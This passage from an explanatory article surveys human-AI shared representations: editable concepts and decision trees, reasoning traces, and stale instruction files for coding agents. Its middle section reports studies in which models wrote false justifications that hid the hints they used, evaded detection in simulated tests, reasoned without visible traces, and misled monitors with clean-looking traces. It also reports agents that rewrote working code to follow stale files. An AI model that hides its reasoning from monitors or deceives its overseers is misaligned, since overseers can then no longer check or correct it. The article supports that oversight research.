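Adding concepts reduces the need for leakage but gives people more to read. Furby and colleagues cite a study in which participants preferred to see no more than 32 concepts, and Bogani and colleagues used only six to avoid overloading people.

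The best compromise depends on what the layer is for. If a doctor will rely on it to correct diagnoses, a strict model with somewhat lower accuracy may be better, because its answer follows entirely from values the doctor can see. If people mainly want the most accurate answer and will only occasionally correct some of the values, some leakage may be acceptable. In that case, developers should test partial corrections before letting users make them.

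### Editing the rule with CoExplain

Correcting a concept fixes only one case, so if the arthritis formula gives too much weight to spurs, the radiologist would have to correct the result for patient after patient. *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes CoExplain, a system that lets people change the rule itself. CoExplain works on tables whose quantities already have names, such as age and cholesterol, so it doesn't have to extract concepts from an image.

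The person and the AI edit the same decision tree, which is a flowchart of questions such as "Is the house older than 50 years?" that leads to a prediction. They can work on it in three ways:

- Read: CoExplain trains a tree to imitate a neural network's predictions and shows it to the person.
- Write: the person adds, deletes or changes questions, and CoExplain converts the tree into a neural network with the same structure.
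- Enhance: CoExplain trains that network on data and presents the result as a revised tree, which the person can accept in whole or in part.

The conversion turns logic into arithmetic. If p and q are 1 when two conditions are true and 0 when they are false, "p and q" becomes max(0, p + q − 1), which is 1 only when both are true. Because the network's units can also take values between 0 and 1, training can adjust the rule gradually, such as by moving an age limit from 38 to 40. The person can lock a limit, and two sliders control how closely the new tree must match the old one in structure and in predictions.

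Chen and colleagues tested the system with 43 people recruited through a university. One group could only read the AI's tree, one could edit a tree by hand, and one had the full system. The tasks were to predict people's incomes, house prices and heart disease. To make the person and the AI disagree, the researchers first had participants study a guideline rule based on different data than the AI was originally trained on.

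| Result | Read only | Edit by hand | CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| People correctly predicted the AI's answer: income | 77% | 88% | 92% |
| People correctly predicted the AI's answer: house prices | 62% | 90% | 88% |
| People correctly predicted the AI's answer: heart disease | 74% | 93% | 94% |
| AI's accuracy on its original kind of data | 79% | 60% | 70% |
| AI's accuracy on the guideline's kind of data | 50% | 71% | 76% |
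| Average editing time | – | 7.2 minutes | 3.4 minutes |

People who could edit the tree were much better at predicting what the AI would do, partly because they had written the rules. One of them said, "I know the rule well because I created it." Their better predictions show that they understood the AI they had edited, but not that they made better decisions with it.

Editing by hand made the AI much less accurate on its original kind of data, and CoExplain's revisions recovered about half of the loss. Whether the remaining loss matters depends on which data better represents future cases. The edited AIs did better on the guideline's kind of data, as expected when people edit towards a guideline, but the overall difference between the three groups on that data was not statistically significant.

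In an earlier study of 14 people, most preferred rules that made sense to them over more accurate ones. This preference helps when people know something the data does not contain, but harms when they are wrong. People can also defer too much. Participants accepted about 90% of CoExplain's suggested edits, and one allowed a complete restructuring because "the AI will just give me a better one". The trees in the study had at most four levels of questions. A much larger tree would be harder to follow, and Chen and colleagues suggest dividing it into parts that people can edit separately.

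### Concepts that people have no word for

All these systems use concepts that people already have, but a model that outperforms people may rely on concepts that people don't have. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal numbers that corresponded to unfamiliar ideas about chess. They kept a pattern only if it was not typical of human play and examples of it could teach another version of the program to choose the same moves.

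Four grandmasters tried to solve chess positions that illustrated these concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions and tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often in the new positions than in the first set. The study had only four players and no comparison group, so practice may explain part of the improvement. It still suggests that experts can learn a machine's concept from examples, without first having a word for it.

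People can edit a learned concept only if they have a way to refer to it. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes inventing new words, both for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that existing words do not convey precisely to a machine. A useful word would be general enough to apply in many situations but specific enough to convey precise information.

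Researchers added new words to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent those words, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. One word let them control the length of the model's answers, and another made the answers more varied. A person could put such a word in an instruction like any other word, so it would be easier to use than a string of raw numbers.

People understand length, so they can check whether the model has followed a length instruction by counting words. With an unfamiliar machine concept, they would first have to establish through examples that they and the model use the word the same way. A grandmaster who has just learned one of AlphaZero's ideas may recognise it in a new position, but may not yet know it well enough to notice when AlphaZero has applied it wrongly.

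## Written reasoning as a record that others can check

AlphaZero's moves came without explanation, so researchers had to look for its ideas in its internal numbers. A language model can write out its steps in ordinary language before it answers. This text is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. A trace is usually easy to read, but it may leave out part of what produced the answer or describe steps that the model never used.

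### How a model uses what it has written

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it runs a calculation on everything in the conversation so far, including what it has just written. Its reasoning trace can therefore work like scratch paper. Once the model has written down an intermediate result, it can use that result instead of working it out again.

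Suppose a shop buys 17 boxes of 24 candles and gives away 58 candles. Asked how many are left, the model writes two lines and answers 350:

```
17 × 24 = 408
408 − 58 = 350
```

These lines could have come about in three ways:

- Part of the computation: the model worked out 408, wrote it down, and used the written figure to get 350.
- Partial record: the model used 408, but something it did not mention also influenced the answer, such as a stock note in the shop's files that lists 350 candles.
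- Later justification: the model took 350 from the note and then wrote two lines that lead there.

The trace is the same each time, so nobody can tell these cases apart by reading it. A researcher can learn more by changing a step to see whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work on Claude models that cut traces short, added mistakes to them, or paraphrased them. Applied to the candles, the changes would mean this:

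| Change to the trace | If the answer changes | If the answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Replace 408 with 418 | The model used the written figure | The model ignored the figure, or corrected it silently |
| Remove the second line | The model needed to write that step | The model can subtract without writing it down |
| Reword the lines but keep their meaning | The model relied on something in the wording that readers may not notice, much like leakage in a concept bottleneck | The wording made no difference |

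If the model answers 360 after the first change, it used the written 408 in its computation. An answer of 350 is harder to interpret. *Lie to Me* reports that results also vary with the model, the task and the structure of the trace. A model whose traces pass on arithmetic could therefore still fail on medical questions.

Chatbot users usually can't edit the trace midway, and some products show only a summary. For these users the trace is an explanation, though the same text can be a shared representation for a researcher who can edit it.

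### Legible, correct and faithful

Legibility is whether a reader can follow the trace. Correctness is whether its steps are right. Faithfulness, in the definition that *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) uses, is how far the written steps correspond to the reasoning the model actually used. A trace can have any one of these properties without the other two:

| What happens | Legible? | Correct? | Faithful? |
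|---|---|---|---|
| The model copies 350 from the stock note, then writes "17 × 24 = 418, and 418 − 58 = 350" | Yes | No | No |
| The model copies 350 from the note, then writes a valid derivation in a shorthand that nobody else can read | No | Yes | No |
| The model works in that shorthand, makes a slip, and carries it through to an answer of 360 | No | No | Yes |

A shop owner who only wants to know whether 350 is right needs legible, correct steps, wherever they came from. Faithfulness matters to anyone who wants to predict what the model will do next time. If the model copied its answer from the note, it will be wrong whenever the note is wrong, however good the written arithmetic looks.

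*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes an easy-to-run test in which a language model scores traces for legibility and coverage, meaning whether a trace contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. A high score does not guarantee faithfulness. If the model that wrote the trace copies 350 from the note and then writes out the correct sum, the trace includes everything needed to reach 350 but omits the note.

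### Training a model to write checkable solutions

Developers can train models directly for legibility. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), using school maths problems and models from the GPT-4 family, which are now long out of date.

In one study, researchers trained a model only to get the right answer. Its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways, and became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct. Human contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was right. They did this reliably before the training, but were slower and less accurate afterwards. Their accuracy and speed declined most on problems that the model often got wrong, which is where people most need to check.

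Kirchner and colleagues then trained a large "prover", which writes solutions, alongside a much smaller "verifier", which estimates whether they are correct. Each round had two stages:

1. The verifier learns from solutions already known to be right or wrong, including some that the prover wrote in earlier rounds.
2. The prover practises two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns a reward for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.

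The next verifier learns from the convincing mistakes in the sneaky solutions. Without them, it might learn to accept any solution that looks good.

Over the rounds, the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions, even though the prover had trained only against the small verifier. By the end, the solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and were correct much more often, though less often than those of the model trained only for right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap a "legibility tax". The contractors also became worse at recognising sneaky solutions as wrong, though this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

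The verifier worked best when it was weaker than the prover, but not too weak. When the verifier was as large as the prover, solutions were accurate but hard to follow. When the verifier was trained with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that better settings would have fixed both problems.

They suggest that a model could avoid the tax by reasoning in whatever form works best and then writing a separate, clean solution that proves to the reader that the answer is right. In mathematics, that solution could be a Lean proof, though it would not show the reader how the model found the answer.

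The contractors judged whole solutions, but the students in the 2025 study by Zhou and colleagues also had to find the faulty step. They found it more often with an interactive graph than with plain text. Both studies used school maths, where solutions are short enough to read in full. The traces of current models can run to tens of thousands of words, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). A person reading 250 words a minute would need two hours for 30,000 words.

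Developers therefore often give the job to another language model, called a monitor. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes this as common practice for overseeing agents. The monitor may review the agent's actions, its trace, or both.

### Influences that the trace omits

A monitor that reads only the trace can't detect an influence that the trace omits. In April 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested how often this happens by adding hints to test questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the trace mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame.

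In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models often wrote false arguments for those answers without mentioning the hints. Such a trace justifies an answer the model has already chosen, and a reader who doesn't know about the hint may find it persuasive.

Exame also reports a reply by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who showed that a hint can influence the written steps without appearing in them. For example, a hint might lead a model to consider option B first, and the model might then choose its answer for the reasons it writes down, so its trace would be incomplete but not made up. For some models, more than half of the traces that had failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures.

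If a trace doesn't mention an influence, that is poor evidence that the influence was absent, but the 25% figure does not mean that the other 75% of traces were made up. The models date from early 2025, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones.

Researchers can also check whether a model justifies its answers after the fact by asking it pairs of questions that cannot both be answered yes. If a model says that the Danube is longer than the Rhine, then says that the Rhine is longer than the Danube, and gives a plausible argument each time, the arguments probably did not determine the answers. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* reports that models trained to write long traces are generally more faithful, but still not entirely so.

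### Solving more with less written down

A trace should be most informative when the model can't solve the problem without writing. Few people can multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads, so when they use paper, most of their work is written down. Similarly, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* cites research showing that a model needs its trace for sufficiently difficult tasks. How difficult depends on how much the model can do without writing.

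Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this advantage might not last. The 41 authors, from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, AISI and other organisations, recommended monitoring traces alongside other safety methods, while accepting that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed. They also asked developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability, which AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

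OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examined two rough indicators of monitorability: how well a model solves problems without a trace, and how well it can control what its trace contains. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training also reasoned better without a trace, and some design changes also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on model-written text could increase a model's control over its trace.

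OpenAI calls both indicators imperfect but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning traces. In March, it had reported a more reassuring finding, that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their traces.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that better text prediction goes with better unwritten reasoning. Developers are unlikely to avoid this by making models worse at predicting text, because that would also make them less capable.

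The following month, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. Taylor and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, and it did so without writing any working. The limit for models AISI had previously tested was about six minutes. AISI also found that recent models avoided detection in simulated tests more often than earlier ones.

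A model this capable can solve the candle problem without writing anything. If a researcher changes 408 to 418 and the model still answers 350, the result shows little about how it reasons on harder problems. As models solve harder problems without writing, they need to write less of their reasoning, though they may still write it and it may still be accurate. According to the Russian business magazine Инк, OpenAI's researchers also caution that a model's ability to control its trace does not prove that it intends to deceive.

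Developers can keep more of the reasoning in writing if they are willing to use more computing power. In earlier OpenAI research, a fairly small model with a long trace reportedly sometimes matched a stronger model with a short one. The small model is easier to monitor, but the extra computing power its long trace needs is another kind of legibility tax.

Training the trace itself is riskier. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* explains that if developers reward traces for being shorter or more readable, the traces may stop reflecting the model's actual reasoning. OpenAI has committed to not training the traces of its frontier reasoning models directly in this way.

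In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) propose rewarding a reasoning trace for how much it reveals about the model's output. No person or monitor has to grade the trace, so the model does not learn to satisfy a particular grader. They tried this on three models whose traces had become less monitorable, for instance through training to shorten them, and monitorability improved in all three. But a reader can sometimes predict the answer from a trace without learning what caused it. If a hint leads a model to choose B, and the trace gives a false argument for B, the reader can still predict that the answer will be B.

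### What a clean trace is worth

Good evidence supports keeping reasoning traces. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring traces can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the conference paper on the same work, adds that longer traces are typically easier to monitor.

But Brodsky (2026) reports in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* that a trace can also mislead a checker. In a simulation that Exame describes, AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra review records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. GPT-6.2 Astra missed the violation in 19% of the records when it saw only the actions, and in 51% when it also saw the full trace. OpenAI's documentation does not explain the difference or give the number of records, so the figures may not apply elsewhere. AISI points out that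 models from the same family may share blind spots.

A trace that records a fault is much stronger evidence that the fault exists than a clean trace is that there is none. Suppose that 10 of 100 answers depend on an improper hint, that the trace records this in 25% of those cases, and that it never records a hint the model did not use. On average, reading all the traces catches 2.5 of the 10. Of the 97.5 answers with clean traces, 7.5 still depend on a hint. A clean trace therefore lowers the chance that an answer depends on a hint only from 10% to 7.7%.

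Reading the traces was still worthwhile if it took little effort, because it caught a quarter of the bad answers. It does harm if the reader sees a clean trace and skips another check that would have caught more. A reader with time for both should probably judge the result or the actions before reading the trace. None of these studies tested that order, but in the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people followed wrong advice less often with designs that made them stop and think, including one that asked for their own choice first.

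### Objecting to one part of the reasoning

Even a trace that accurately reports a system's reasoning can be hard to correct when it is long and the assumption that matters is buried in the middle. *Rationalize* (Dasgupta, Battula and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people and AI systems set out their reasoning under shared headings: purpose, question, information, concepts, assumptions, inferences, implications and point of view. The person can then object to one element instead of rejecting the whole answer.

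Suppose an analyst asks why a company's defect rate has jumped, and the AI system attributes the jump to a new supplier. The analyst could reply that the system has wrongly assumed that every factory counts defects the same way, which is more informative than a thumbs down. The analyst also states a purpose and assumptions, so the system can point out a mismatch.

Displaying all eight elements every time would give people a lot to read. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest emphasising different ones depending on the roles that the person and the AI system are playing:

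| Person and AI system | What they are doing | Elements to emphasise |
|---|---|---|
| Explorer and Guide | Looking for something worth investigating | Purpose, question, point of view |
| Investigator and Informant | Answering a specific question | Information, inferences, implications |
| Teacher and Student | Correcting how one of them understands the subject | Concepts, assumptions, information |
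| Judge and Advocate | Deciding whether a result is acceptable | Implications, assumptions, point of view |

The proposal is conceptual, so it is unclear whether the headings would help people find more mistakes. As with a displayed plan, the text under a heading may not determine what the system does. The analyst can test this by correcting the assumption about the factories and asking again. If the system still identifies the supplier as the cause but gives a different reason, its conclusion probably did not depend on that assumption.

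## How shared files fall out of date

Suppose the analyst who corrected the assumption about the factories saves a note for the whole team and its AI agents: "The northern factory counts repaired items as defects." The note is accurate in March. In June the factory changes how it counts, and nobody edits the note. In September an agent reads it and adjusts the defect rate for a difference that no longer exists.

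Drift is the growing gap between a stored artefact and the work or intention it should describe. It affects artefacts that outlast the conversation that produced them, such as goals, specifications, meeting records, and the instruction files that coding agents read at the start of every session. People can notice and repair a misunderstanding during a conversation, but a file stays the same until somebody edits it, and an agent may have no other way to learn that the work or intention has changed.

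### Plans and the work around them

The problem is older than language models. Suchman (1985), in *Plans and Situated Actions*, argued that nobody can fix in advance what an instruction will mean in every situation, and that people work this out as they act, using the plan as one resource among others. In the lecture notes *planer og situert handling*, Svein (2023) quotes Suchman's 1987 book on the same subject, in which Suchman argues that plans no more control actions than a map controls a traveller's movements.

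According to AcaWiki's summary of *Taking CSCW seriously*, Kjeld Schmidt and Liam Bannon argued in 1992 that people who receive shared information still have to interpret it, and doubted that anyone could keep a handbook complete and up to date. They also discussed "articulation work", the continuing effort of fitting people's tasks together, such as settling who does what next and dealing with surprises. A written plan can make this work easier, but somebody still has to do it. An agent that only reads the plan misses whatever colleagues have settled since it was written.

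### Two teams and a shared repository

Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, studied two teams and their own working environment at Microsoft Research.

The first team was a small group of scientists who analyse large biological data sets and rarely meet in person. The researchers interviewed and observed four of its members between March and June 2026. The team kept its notes, slides, data definitions and specifications in a repository, a shared store of files that both people and agents used.

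Before settling a specification, the team often held what Lindley and colleagues call a question loop, in which an agent asked one question at a time and members gathered around the screen to agree on each answer. Once, three colleagues gave three different answers to the same question. If the agent hadn't asked it, each might have continued working from a different assumption.

Participants in these sessions built common ground, but much of it was not shared with anyone else. The tools were designed for one user, so the discussion behind an answer often wasn't recorded in the specification or passed on to the agent. A colleague who took over the work received code and results, but not always the reasons for them. The repository did not highlight changes, and members did not necessarily check it for updates.

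The second team, seven people in machine-learning research, relied on regular meetings to plan and review its work. Between meetings, members could believe they shared an objective while understanding its priorities or success criteria slightly differently. Slides recorded the team's decisions, but rarely the trade-offs or rejected options. Anyone who missed a meeting usually caught up by talking to a colleague, which left no record. Members also reported that agents widened the gap between what the team produced and what any one person understood.

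The researchers tried to capture as much of this context as possible in their own repository, the Assembly. It held goals, specifications, agent instructions and transcripts of all 186 meetings during the study. Agents consulted the goals and specifications first, but these often stayed the same while the team's reasoning changed in meetings and in conversations with agents. The conversations with agents did not enter the shared record, and there were so many transcripts that it was hard to tell what an agent was working from. An agent could therefore act on an old goal even when its files contained the team's latest thinking.

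### One meeting through the cycle

Lindley and colleagues describe shared understanding as a cycle of building, acting, drifting and rebuilding. Their main example is a meeting at which the Assembly team wanted to show its technology to an engineering stakeholder and explore working together:

1. Build: the team wrote the purpose of the meeting in a goal file. With an agent's help, it turned this into a specification with an outline and a timeline.
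2. Act: another agent generated a presentation from the two files. By using them, the team treated both as good enough to act on at that moment.
3. Drift: people could then improve the presentation without updating the specification. After the meeting, both files described a past event, but they would look just as they had before.
4. Rebuild: suppose a colleague wants to reuse the files for another meeting. The team has to decide what still holds. The purpose may be the same while the timeline, the audience and the sources are not.

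A file's text does not show whether the file is current or historical, whether later work upheld or replaced it, or how many people accept it. Lindley and colleagues call these "coordination properties" and stress that coworkers can disagree about them. For example, one person may think a piece of evidence needs no more checking, while another thinks it does.

Teams do not need to repair every difference. Lindley and colleagues recommend rebuilding at "consequential moments", when someone is about to act on a file whose status is uncertain and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to others. An old timeline does little harm in an archive, but it matters if an agent is about to use it to send invitations.

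The framework is plausible, but nobody has tested it prospectively, for instance by predicting where a new project will go wrong. It is based on studies of small groups, one of which was the researchers themselves, and AI helped analyse the material. The cases show how shared files can fail the people who use them, but they don't measure how often this happens.

### What instruction files do for coding agents

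Evidence from software projects is easier to measure. Many projects contain an instruction file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that describes the code and the team's conventions. This file applies to every task in the project, unlike a specification in spec-driven development, which often covers one piece of work.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether these files help. They collected 138 tasks from 12 Python projects whose developers had written such a file, and added 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, an established benchmark whose projects had none. Four coding agents attempted every task both without a file and with an AI-written one. On the 138 new tasks, they also used the developers' own file. An attempt succeeded if the finished code passed all the tests.

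The AI-written files lowered the average success rate by 0.5% on the benchmark tasks and by 2% on the new ones. The developers' files raised it by 2.4%. All three changes could be due to chance, but the developers' files did significantly better than the AI-written ones.

AI-written files raised the cost more clearly, by 20% on the benchmark tasks and 23% on the new ones. The table shows the average cost of one of the new tasks.

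| Model behind the agent | No file | AI-written file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $1.15 | $1.33 | $1.30 |
| GPT-5.2 | $0.38 | $0.57 | $0.54 |
| GPT-5.1 mini | $0.18 | $0.20 | $0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | $0.13 | $0.15 | $0.15 |

The agents paid attention to the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, an average of 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when the file did not. With a file, they also ran more tests, searched more and read more. But descriptions of the project's layout did not help them reach the relevant code in fewer steps. GPT-5.1 mini took longer, partly because it kept looking for and rereading instruction files that were already in its context.

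In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) tested two agents on real tasks from three Python projects. The agents had no context file, the whole file in view throughout, or a set of topic files to consult when needed. Each agent attempted each task three times under each arrangement, for a total of 288 runs.

| Agent | No file | Whole file in view | Topic files on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
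| Claude Code (15 tasks) | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Codex (17 tasks) | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The study was small, and Khatri estimates that it would take 120 to 200 tasks to reliably detect a difference of 10 percentage points. For two of the projects, the topic files held far more text than the instruction file, so the last two columns differ in content as well as delivery.

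Khatri's examination of the near-misses suggests why following a file closely may not lead to more success. In one task, the agent had to refresh a login token before a problem arose, but it wrote code that retried after a failure. In another, the agent knew the rule it had to enforce but connected the check incorrectly. Both failures came from a lack of coding skill rather than missing information about the project.

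Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and fails 45, and only three of those failures come from not knowing something in the file. Even a perfect file can raise successes only from 55 to 58. But if the file also contains an instruction to run extra checks, the agent will spend time and money on them in all 100 tasks.

The files can still be useful for information that an agent can't easily discover. One of Khatri's projects included a warning that its full test suite took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.7 times per attempt without the file, 2.4 times with the file in view, and 1.7 times with the topic files. Its average working time fell from about 45 minutes to 34 with either kind of file. These results come from only five tasks, and Codex was no faster, so the improvement may be due to chance.

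Both experiments also measured success by tests, which may not check whether the code follows the team's conventions. If a team wants its agents to use uv, a line in the file telling them to seems to work very well. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting the files to such requirements when the project's ordinary documentation does not already cover them. The models in both studies are no longer the strongest. Better ones will fail less often, but they should also need less help finding their way around the code.

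### When the file and the code disagree

Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, ran an existing documentation checker on instruction files from 356 repositories. In 23.0% of the repositories, the checker flagged at least one reference to something that no longer existed in the code, but it flagged only 1.3% of the individual references it could follow. When one of the researchers inspected 50 of the flagged references, 32 were actually outdated.

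In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) followed such files through each project's history. They checked 41,090 statements about where files and folders are, from more than 3,000 projects, and estimate that 2.2% were wrong. The figure for README files, which developers write for people, was 3.5%. Statements that went stale usually did so within a month of being written. Developers or their agents corrected 61% of the stale statements, most of them in the same change that moved the code. The others had been wrong for a median of 59 days. The study followed each statement for a median of only 1.7 months, so it shows little about statements that take longer to go stale.

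Rules about how parts of the code may use one another were less reliable. Ghimire and Damian confirmed that 33 of 184 such rules (18%) were already broken on the day they were written, usually by older code. One project banned imports of an interface library that the team was removing, but the code still imported it in 132 places. The rule had always described what the team wanted the code to become, so the gap was not drift.

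An agent that finds such a conflict has to decide which source to follow. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects to test this. In each, the instruction file prescribed one set of conventions and the existing code consistently used another. Claude Code and Codex then added a feature to each project, in 320 runs altogether.

When the agents had no guidance about the conflict, 90.1% of their choices followed the outdated file. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those.

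Xu and Wu attribute this to agents receiving the file as an instruction and the code as output from a tool that opens files. Developers train models to give tool output less authority than instructions, so that an attacker can't take control by hiding commands in a web page. Agents therefore give an outdated description of the code more weight than the code itself.

These conflicts were artificial, but outdated files also mislead agents in real work. *Codified Context* (2026) describes a combat specification that mentioned data fields the project had replaced. An agent used the specification to connect the damage calculations to the old system. The new code looked correct, and the mistake appeared only in testing.

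### Keeping files and work together

Xu and Wu also tested adding one sentence to the user's own instructions, telling the agent to follow the existing code when it conflicts with the documentation and to report each conflict. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and every run passed its tests. This is the strongest experimental evidence for any remedy here, and adding the sentence takes almost no effort.

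But the code was the right guide in all of those projects. In the project that was removing an interface library, the same sentence could lead an agent to import the library in a 133rd place, following the existing code. A general rule about which source to follow doesn't distinguish an outdated description from an unfinished goal.

Teams can make that distinction by marking the status of each statement. Ghimire and Damian recommend stating the target, the current exceptions and the direction of change. The rule about the library could read: "Goal: remove this library. Old screens still use it. Do not add it to new ones." Ghimire and Damian did not test whether agents follow such labels. A label can also go out of date, because somebody has to change "goal" to "done" once the library is gone.

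Automatic checks can catch some drift without anyone having to remember to look. Software can check that every path named in an instruction file exists, or test a rule against the code. LeanMarathon similarly rejects a change until its prose and formal graphs match. *Codified Context* includes a program that warns the agent at the start of a session if the code has changed but the related specification has not.

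In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) recommends storing a hash of the source that an instruction depends on. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, so a different hash shows that the source has changed. The instruction may still be right, but the change is a reason to reread it.

Treude and Baltes and Ghimire and Damian show that such checks find real errors but also raise many false alarms. In Ghimire and Damian's study, only 42% of the paths that the software could not find in the repository were errors. About half of the sentences that stated a rule could not be checked automatically, for example because they named parts of the system that did not correspond to any folder. No such program can determine whether a team still wants what its goal file describes.

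Recording the reason for a decision helps with those cases, because a reader can check whether the reason still applies. If the factory note had included "because its software cannot separate repaired items", news of a software upgrade would have been a cue to review the note. Reasons are often missing. Ghimire and Damian cite a survey of agent instructions in which 74% gave no reason. The evidence that reasons help comes mainly from interviews and observation, as with the science team's handovers. Saving everything also has limits, as with the Assembly's 186 transcripts. Lindley and colleagues suggest recording only the reasoning that people would later need to judge a decision.

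Jarmak advises giving each instruction an owner, a reason, an event that triggers a review, and a condition for deleting it. This is sensible engineering advice, but it doesn't come from an experiment. Naming an owner makes it clear who should update the file, though the file may then reflect only that person's understanding.

Handovers are a natural time for review, because the next person or agent is about to rely on what the file contains. An agent could borrow from the scientists' question sessions and ask both colleagues what is still true, what remains uncertain and who needs to check it. Nobody has yet measured whether this prevents errors. The history of instruction files also suggests that waiting for a handover is often too late, since people mostly either corrected a stale statement along with the code or left it alone. The best time to update the factory note was June, when the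 factory changed its counting method. If nobody did so then, the agent should at least ask the factory before adjusting the September figures.
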